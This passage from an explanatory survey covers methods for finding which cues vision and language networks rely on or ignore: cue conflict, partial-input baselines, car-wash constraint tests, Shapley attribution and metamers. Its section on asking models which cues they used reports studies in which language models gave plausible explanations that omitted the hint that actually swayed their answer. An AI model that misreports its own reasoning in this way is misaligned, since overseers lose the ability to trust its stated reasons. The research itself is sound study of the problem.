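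Later models go by shape more often. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), one very large network had a shape bias of 87%. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Most scored between 53% and 74%, and rewording the question could lower the score to 49% or raise it to 72%. Size and language training may both matter, because smaller image-only networks still tend to favour texture. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard encoders mostly followed texture on a small set of images whose shape and texture conflicted, and adding language to their training shifted them towards shape.

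Shape bias leaves out every image that a network labels as neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The convolutional networks they tested gave neither label for most images when they could choose from all the ImageNet labels. On average, they gave the shape's label 4% of the time and the texture's label 21%. When the researchers restricted the possible answers, those figures rose to 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages would rise from 16% to 40%.

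A higher shape-bias score can also be misleading. Training networks to resist tiny adversarial changes raised their shape bias on the original images, but Kim and colleagues measured shape and texture separately and found that the training had not made the networks better at using either. The images are part of the problem, because style transfer sometimes hides the shape or makes the texture unrecognisable. In a study with 88 people, agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

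### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three further objections to the original experiment. The "texture" also contained colour and pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the object's shape did. The icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

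They instead weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduced texture while mostly preserving edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images, with each person seeing only one version of each image. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

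| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have made this look like a texture bias. The comparison between rows is convincing because people and networks were tested on the same shuffled images. A ResNet-50 with basic training did far worse than people. Modern training more than doubled its score without changing the architecture, so the weakness came largely from how it was trained.

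Comparing columns is riskier, because the changes differ in strength. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling the 36 tiles left about 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. A network that relied equally on both cues might therefore still lose more accuracy from shuffling.

The two experiments may not contradict each other. Like the imaginary star-and-moon network that gave location three times the weight of shape, a real network could follow texture in every conflict and still get the right answer from shape once a filter removes the texture. Cue conflict identifies the cue with the larger weight, while suppression tests whether the remaining cues are sufficient. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and close to zero with only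 colour. This is better evidence that shape alone can be enough for a correct answer.

Kim and colleagues take a third approach and show each cue alone. Ten of their categories have a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. They score a network by how high it ranks the correct label. On these images a standard ResNet-50 used texture and shape about equally, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. That supports Burgert's doubts about a strong texture bias. However, because the cues don't conflict, the test measures how well a network recognises each one when it has no alternative. The balance also depends on which categories they chose.

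The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images tended to rely more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images tended to rely more on texture. Fields and housing estates look much the same whatever their outline, so texture may be the sensible cue for recognising them.

### Training and testing on part of the input

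A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only some of the information a task is meant to require. If it still does well, the missing information was not necessary for a good score. In their texture study, Geirhos and colleagues used a baseline called a BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small, separate patches of an image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the BagNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. On photographs repainted in random styles, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. A network can therefore label much of ImageNet without seeing how the parts of an object fit together, but it needs that information for the repainted version.

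The method is also well known from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right for about 67% of one popular dataset and 53% of another. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses and left traces of the intended answer. Words such as "nobody" were common in contradictions because negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it.

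This result shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but models trained on it don't necessarily take that shortcut. A model that receives both sentences might compare them properly, or it might use a different shortcut, such as word overlap, which a later test set called HANS targets. A failed baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a model could need both sentences and still only count the words they share.

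Researchers have found the same weakness in tests of vision-language models. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a set of stress tests on medical benchmarks, leading models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a systematic check, which trains a language model on the text of some of a benchmark's questions, without the images, and tests it on the rest. If the model does well, the wording or the pattern of answers must contain clues to the correct answers.

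A slightly different test removes the image from a model that normally receives one. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions with the image and 65% without it. The image must have changed its answers to at least 15% of the questions, but it may have changed many more, some for better and some for worse. A correct answer without the image may come from medical knowledge, a lucky guess or a question that appeared in the training data, and the model may still use the image when it has one. A more direct test would replace the image with a similar one that requires a different answer.

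### Distance and the car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there too. The company Opper AI later tried the question on 53 models. On a single attempt, 42 recommended walking, and only five models answered correctly ten times out of ten.

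One question cannot reveal which cue produced the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined this with seven open-weight language models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Instead of letting a model write a reply, they calculated how likely it was to answer with each of two words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive". The researchers used several phrasings of the question and averaged the scores.

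They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In the conflict condition, the user wanted to wash a car, so driving was always right. In the control condition, the user wanted a coffee, so walking made sense for a short trip. A model that used the goal properly should favour driving to the car wash at every distance, but switch from walking to driving for the coffee as the distance grows.

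| Model | Car wash: score at 10 m | Coffee shop: score at 10 m | Car wash: first distance favouring "drive" | Coffee shop: first distance favouring "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

The models used the goal of washing a car as a cue, but distance outweighed it. The goal lowered the preference for walking in all seven models, by between 2.0 and 10.1 points on average. Still, the conflict curve kept much the same shape as the control curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Six models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving only as the distance grew.

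GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, answering all six phrasings of the original question correctly. Its preference for driving also rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.92, but it favoured driving at every distance. Such a slope need not be a mistake, since a person who knows that the car must be there could also find driving more obviously right at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres. The model did worse when the user had a flat tyre and needed a new one. It slightly favoured walking to the tyre shop at 10 metres and got only four of the six phrasings right. Its correct answers about the car wash may therefore have depended on a fairly small shift towards driving being just large enough.

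Other constraints produced larger shifts. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, five of six models chose the right shop at every price tested. When the user had a heavy purchase to bring home, four of six chose correctly at every distance. The conflict and control curves were still positively correlated, but this did not change most of the answers. The models therefore do not underweight every unstated requirement.

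### Why the size of an effect depends on the replacement

Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question to see which mattered more. In the first version of their study, they reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal, but that range depended on how they replaced the words.

They had three kinds of replacement. One put a blank in place of the phrase. Another used vaguer wording, changing the goal to "take care of something" and the distance to "not far from my home". The third used a phrase with the opposite implication, so that the user wanted to buy a coffee, or the car wash was 100 kilometres away. The current version of the study reports the ratio for each kind separately:

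| Model | Blank | Vaguer wording | Opposite implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

The original range matches the last column for the six models in the first version, which did not include GPT-OSS-120B. Moving the car wash from 100 metres to 100 kilometres multiplies the distance by a thousand, and the goal can't be changed as drastically. The vaguer wording weakens the distance cue too little, because "not far from my home" still suggests a short walk. With that wording, the goal influenced GPT-OSS-120B twice as much as distance did.

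The researchers now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking. The curves are better evidence because they show how the answer changes over a stated range of distances, without anyone having to decide what size of change in the goal would be equivalent. Comparing smoothed and shuffled images has the same weakness as the ratio, because both results depend on how much of the cue the researcher changed as well as how much the model relies on it.

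### Pairs that differ in one fact

Most tests of hidden constraints only include questions where the constraint applies. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), for example, asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car, and whether to walk or sail to a repair dock to get a damaged boat fixed. Eight models averaged 40% on such questions. The low score is good evidence that models miss the constraint, but a high score would be harder to interpret, because a model could do very well by always recommending the vehicle, without considering why the vehicle had to be there.

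Li and colleagues therefore built 100 paired tests. In the active version of each scenario, an unstated constraint makes one action necessary. In the removed version, a small edit removes the constraint, so the other action is better. In a made-up example, both versions might ask whether to walk or drive to a pharmacy, which serves customers at a drive-through window in the active version and at a walk-up counter in the removed version. The goal and the possible answers stay the same.

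The researchers' earlier benchmark used much looser rewrites. One changed washing the car to collecting a gift card from the car wash, which changes the purpose of the trip. Those rewrites differed in length from the originals by an average of 10.2 words, compared with 0.25 words in the new pairs. Five people judged every version of each scenario, and the researchers kept a scenario only if the edit reversed the judges' preferred action. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers dropped 41 of the 141 candidates, either because they failed or because the set had already reached 100 and there was no need to repair them.

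Let p_A be how often a model chooses the action that the constraint calls for when the constraint is active, and p_R how often it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. The model's selectivity is:

S = p_A − p_R

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit and 0 for a model that ignores the edit, whichever answer it tends to give.

Selectivity also shows how far a one-sided test can mislead. Accuracy on the active questions is p_A. On the removed questions the other action is correct, so accuracy there is 1 − p_R. The average of the two is the paired accuracy:

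paired accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from p_A gives the difference between the one-sided and the paired score:

p_A − (1 + S) / 2 = (p_A + p_R − 1) / 2

The difference is positive whenever the model chooses the constraint's action in more than half of the questions across both versions. A model that always outputs "drive" has p_A and p_R both equal to 1, so it scores 100% on a one-sided test and 50% on a paired one, and has a selectivity of 0.

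Claude Opus 4.6 is a less extreme case. Its p_A was 1.00 and its p_R was 0.18, so its selectivity was about 0.82 and its paired accuracy about 0.91. It chose the constraint's action in nearly a fifth of the cases where that action was no longer the better one, but a one-sided test would have missed these errors and given it a perfect score.

The table gives results for all ten models, sampled in July 2026. The last column covers only the active questions in which an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question.

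| Model | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
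| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Measuring accuracy only on the active questions overstates every model's performance and changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on the active questions but fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 does better than Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on the active questions but is less selective than either. In the rating rounds, people had a p_A of 0.97 and a p_R of 0.10, which gives a selectivity of 0.87. That is only a rough benchmark, because it includes scenarios that the researchers later dropped, and they used the raters' own answers to choose which scenarios to keep.

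The models make two separate errors. They apply absent constraints at a similar rate in every type of scenario, but they miss active constraints mostly in scenarios where an object has to be present. The average p_A was 0.73 for those scenarios and at least 0.92 for every other type. When the user wanted new tyres fitted on a car at a shop across the street, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

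### Testing prompts and graders with pairs

Adding the constraint to the question helped the models that tended to miss it. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly 16 percentage points more often than when they added a clause of similar length and form that did not state it. The uninformative clause had almost no effect, so the gain came from stating the constraint.

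General instructions were less useful. Asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the older benchmark from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions where the constraint applied, which the prompt was supposed to help with. The overall improvement came from questions without the constraint, where accuracy rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

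On the new pairs, the researchers tested three such prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a gain in selectivity that was significant after correction for multiple tests, and that gain was just 0.04. A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. For DeepSeek R1, this prompt raised p_R by 0.31 and cut selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. It hardly affected the active questions, so a test using only those questions would have missed nearly all of the damage.

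Graders can introduce the same bias. Researchers often use a second language model to mark answers, and may give it the same description of the constraint for both versions of a question. Given that description, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to questions with the constraint removed as wrong. This bias would make the model being tested seem unable to set the constraint aside. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with a simple computer check on all 480 answers.

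The paired results also have limits. Models had to choose between two given actions, which is easier to score than ordinary advice but less realistic. Some models may have seen similar questions in training, because the car-wash question had circulated widely since February.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested slightly newer models on free-form requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, the two best scores among 12 models. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers deliberately kept the requests that made a strong model fail. The test also lacked matching requests that can succeed, so it cannot show how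 often a model would object for no reason.

DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided only 14.4% of these traps, although it was the most selective model in the paired test. In the paired test, a model chooses between two actions, but to avoid a trap it must reject the user's plan unprompted. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, more often than it avoided the trap (27.1%). A model can therefore mention a constraint in its answer without changing its recommendation. Probing and activation patching could show whether the missing constraints are present inside the models at all.

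### Asking a language model which cues it used

A language model's explanation of its answer may leave out a cue that changed the answer or cite one that had no effect. Researchers have to check the explanation by changing cues in the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In one set-up, the prompt began with several worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the cue.

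Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Because the two prompts differed only in the hint, this is strong evidence that the written reasoning often omits a cue that affected the answer. The cues it does mention may still have had an influence.

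The car-wash question provides examples of the other error. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that roughly a tenth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 began one answer by recommending walking, then correctly explained why the car needed to be at the car wash. The constraint did not determine the recommendation in either case, but it may have made walking slightly less likely, as it did in the open-weight models. To show that it had no effect, a researcher would need to remove it and find that the probabilities stayed the same.

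A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation can act as a cue for the answer only if it comes first. In Jo's first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials when it received only the question. When the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before choosing an action, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and in terms of the person in the other three.

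Supplying more facts helped less. When the prompt stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway but did not ask the model to describe the task, the model was right in only 6 of 20 trials. Jo did not test a version in which walking was correct, so it is unclear whether describing the task made the model more selective or just more inclined to recommend driving. Still, the result shows that asking for reasons first can change the decision they are supposed to explain.

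Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found more encouraging evidence that models can report which cues they use. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between pairs of options, such as two flats or two loans, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A flat's natural light might count heavily and its quiet surroundings only a little. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers were reasonably close to the weights the models had learned to use.

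The random weights are the strength of this design, because a model that merely described what most people want from a flat would have been wrong about its own choices. Further training on examples of accurate reports made the models' descriptions more accurate, including for choices that the researchers had not trained them to make in a particular way. But the cues in this study were attributes that the question listed by name for the model to rate. In the experiments by Turpin and Chen, the model had to mention an unexpected cue without such a list, and the cue would often have been a poor reason for its answer.

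## Finding ignored information that nobody thought to test

The tests described so far change a cue that someone already suspects, such as texture or the distance to a car wash, and check how the decision responds. But a network can depend on a cue that nobody suspects, such as a trace left by a camera, and it can ignore information that nobody thinks to change. Researchers can search without a guess in three ways. They can divide the credit for an output among all parts of the input, reduce the input to what the decision needs, or construct a different input that produces the same activity inside the network.

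### Sharing the credit among cues

An attribution score is the share of a network's output assigned to one part of the input. For an image, researchers usually show the scores as a heat map, with bright areas marking high scores. Many scores are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP, a widely used method, treats the cues as the players and the network's output as the proceeds.

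Let v(S) be the expected output when only the cues in the set S are known. The cues become known one at a time, and a cue's Shapley value is the average change in v when its turn comes, taken over every possible order. Two cues have only two orders, so the value of the first cue is:

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the cues. Thirty cues have more than a billion subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

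The definition does not specify what value an unknown cue should take, and the choice can completely change the result. Suppose a network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both are 0 in half of the examples and 1 in the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference of 0.5 has to be divided between the two cues.

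The conditional version fills in an unknown cue with values that fit the known ones. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so v(2) = 1. The ignored cue x₂ therefore gets ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25, which is half of the total credit. The interventional version draws the unknown cue from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones. Knowing x₂ then leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x₁ gets the full 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

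The conditional version measures how much knowing a cue helps predict the output, and the interventional version measures how much the output changes when the cue is changed. Only the interventional version fits the working definition of an ignored cue. But it requires running the network on inputs that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, and a trained network's output on them may be close to arbitrary.

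Shapley values do handle redundant cues better than simple removal. For example, max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of the two cues. With both again at 1, setting either cue to 0 leaves the output at 1, as in the star-and-moon example. The Shapley calculation also includes the order in which x₁ becomes known before x₂, and in that order x₁ changes the output.

| Function | Output if x₁ is set to 0 | Output if x₂ is set to 0 | Conditional values of x₁ and x₂ | Interventional values of x₁ and x₂ |
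|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The conditional values are the same for both functions, because the two functions agree on every example in the data.

### Clever Hans strategies

A heat map explains one decision, and nobody can inspect thousands of them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed heat maps for many images of one category and used a clustering algorithm to group similar maps. A person then only has to look at a few examples from each group.

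For pictures of horses, one group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and others highlighted a source tag, a line of text near the edge of about a fifth of the horse pictures. To check whether the classifier used the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. They named such strategies after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to its questioner's body language. The horse classifier was an older kind of image classifier, not a deep network.

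*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) reports similar strategies in models trained without labels. One encoder for medical images could represent two X-rays as similar because both had printed text on them. Such a shortcut can spread further than one in a single classifier, because developers build many other systems on the same encoder.

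### What a score of zero fails to establish

A high attribution score can prompt a researcher to test a cue. It is riskier to treat a score near zero as evidence that a network ignores a cue. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on their measure of patients' survival.

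The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the network's output for an input minus the average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, when the network only adds up separate functions of single cues, each cue gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each cue along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

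The problem arises even with a single cue, because completeness then fixes the cue's score at f(x) minus the average of f over the reference inputs. Suppose x is 0.1, the reference inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a tester wants to know how the network responds to the cue within 0.2 of x. That range contains a fifth of the reference inputs. If f is flat at 0 throughout the range and averages −1.25 over the rest, its overall average is −1, so the cue scores 1 even though it has no effect near x. If f instead rises steeply through 0 at x and has an overall average of 0, the cue scores 0 despite its strong effect there.

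Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one cannot use these scores to distinguish between networks flexible enough to represent such functions. Suppose a tester uses the scores to decide whether a network's output depends on a cue. In the worst case, the tester's rate of correctly detecting dependence plus the rate of correctly ruling it out is at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

The worst case might not be typical of trained networks, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attribution scores with the effect of varying each feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as measuring the network's sensitivity at the input itself, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image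 experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people read heat maps by region, so the image results are weaker evidence against heat maps than they seem.

Scoring groups of features may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution also fails on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but scores for whole groups can succeed. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), a score for the pair would at least show that removing both cues changes the output.

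Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times on changed inputs instead. They calculate that for ten pixels where a watermark might appear, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the networks that depend on those pixels, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Someone also has to guess which ten pixels to test, which attribution was supposed to make unnecessary.

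### Whether people find cues they were not told about

Clustering exposed the source tag because the tag was visible and many of the horse pictures contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested less favourable cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category, then checked how often adding the same cue to a new image switched the network's answer to that category. They classed a network as dependent on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three cues.

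When the researchers knew the cue and used images that contained it, heat maps could reveal that a network depended on the tag or the stripes, but they worked less well for the blur. On images without the cue, heat maps did not reliably separate dependent networks from normal ones, since no map can highlight a tag that is not in the picture. Heat maps also produced false positives, in which normal networks appeared to depend on a cue.

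Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Some saw heat maps, and others saw which training images had most influenced the answer or how sensitive the network was to concepts defined in advance. When the researchers did not warn participants about possible spurious cues, none of the explanations was effective. When they did, only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues.

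*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect unknown cues, and concludes more optimistically that some explanations may be effective. The two results are compatible if explanations contain useful differences that people fail to notice. The experiment with people is more relevant to a developer who relies on looking at heat maps.

### Reducing an input to what is sufficient

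A second approach is to keep removing parts of the input as long as the model's decision stays the same. The remaining input is a sufficient subset, meaning it is enough for the decision on its own.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied such subsets in image classifiers. The basic procedure finds the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, masks it, and repeats until the whole picture is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence is back above a threshold, such as 90%. A 32 × 32-pixel picture takes about 525,000 runs of the network, because every step tries all the remaining pixels. A 224 × 224-pixel picture would take about 1.3 billion, so for large pictures Carter and colleagues used the network's gradients to rank the pixels and masked many at once.

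Networks trained on the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 stayed confident when 95% of a picture was masked. That left about 51 pixels, from which people could not identify the object. Carter and colleagues argue that these pixels are more than noise because they contain patterns sufficient for high accuracy on the benchmark's test images. But a network that had seen the whole picture helped choose the pixels, so their positions could reveal its answer.

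The network may still use the other 95%. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, x₁ and x₂ are each sufficient on their own. Likewise, a picture can contain many separate groups of pixels that are each enough for a confident answer, and a procedure that returns one group misses the others. The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels, as it does when researchers replace words in a prompt. A nearly blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence on it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

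A formal sufficient reason does not depend on the choice of replacement, because it is a set of cues that guarantees the decision whatever values the other cues take. It is minimal if dropping any cue would break the guarantee. A cue that belongs to none of the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision has no role in that decision, although it may matter for other inputs.

Getting this guarantee can take a lot of computation. If each pixel in a 32 × 32 picture could only be black or white, fixing 51 of them would leave 973 free, with 2⁹⁷³ possible settings. A program can use the structure of the network to avoid listing them all, but the problem remains hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete for networks with several layers. Researchers expect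 the time for such problems to grow exponentially in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. Researchers can get the guarantee for small networks but have to settle for masking in large ones.

### Metamers

The third approach keeps the network's activity fixed and looks for a different input, called a metamer, that produces the same activity. The term comes from research on human perception, where two different mixtures of light can look the same because they produce the same response in the eye.

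Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels 24,000 times, leaving the network's parameters alone, to reduce:

mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Here A is the list of activity values for the photograph, A′ is the list for the new image, and the double bars denote the length of a list treated as a vector. The researchers kept a new image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the two images' activity matched more closely than expected by chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images.

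Metamers are different inputs that produce the same activations at some stage of a network. If information flows in only one direction, inputs that match exactly at one stage also match at every later stage. Metamers can therefore show that the network no longer encodes the difference between two inputs. Tests of the final decision cannot show this. In practice, metamers match only approximately, so a little information about the difference may remain.

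Feather and colleagues then asked people to sort the images into 16 categories, using much the same procedure as the original cue-conflict experiment. Metamers from early stages usually looked like the original photograph. Those from the latest stages often looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing, although the network still gave the right label. People's accuracy fell from early to late stages for all ten networks in the first two experiments. It also fell for networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

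Neither texture bias nor training with labels explains the result. Networks that rely more on shape because they were trained on repainted pictures had metamers that were just as hard to recognise, and networks trained without labels produced similar metamers. Training networks to resist small adversarial changes made their metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs.

Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network and not required by the task. People might have peculiarities too, which researchers cannot test for in the same way without access to the brain's activity. But several changes to design and training made the networks' metamers more recognisable to people, so at least some of the mismatch between networks and people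 is avoidable.

Some metamers are bound to exist. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the independent directions in which a tiny change to the input leaves a network's activity almost unchanged:

ignored directions = size of the input − rank of the Jacobian

The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each activity value responds to a small change in each input value, and its rank cannot exceed the number of activity values. A typical image network takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and produces 1,000 outputs, so small changes to the image in at least 149,528 independent directions leave the outputs almost unchanged. Metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity, are therefore unavoidable in such a network, and they are a problem only when the ignored directions include changes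 that matter for the task.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues looked for such changes. They built an image network that can be run backwards, so the numbers in its final layer completely determine the input. The network uses only 1,000 of these numbers to choose among the ImageNet categories. It misclassified 29.5% of test images, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 and 30.4% for a ResNet-18, so it is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary networks.

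The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers the network used to classify one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same category probabilities as the first. This worked with almost any pair of images. An approximate version of the attack also worked on a ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards, so the reversible design was not the cause.

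Here the ignored information included what the picture showed. Because these images are artificial, Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the effect with handwritten digits. In one version, they added to each training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. In another, the background texture revealed it. At test time, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

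| Network | Errors in training, pixel version | Errors without the pixel | Errors in training, texture version | Errors with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0% | 73.8% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network | 0% | 57.1% | 0.2% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, new training method | 0.02% | 34.7% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

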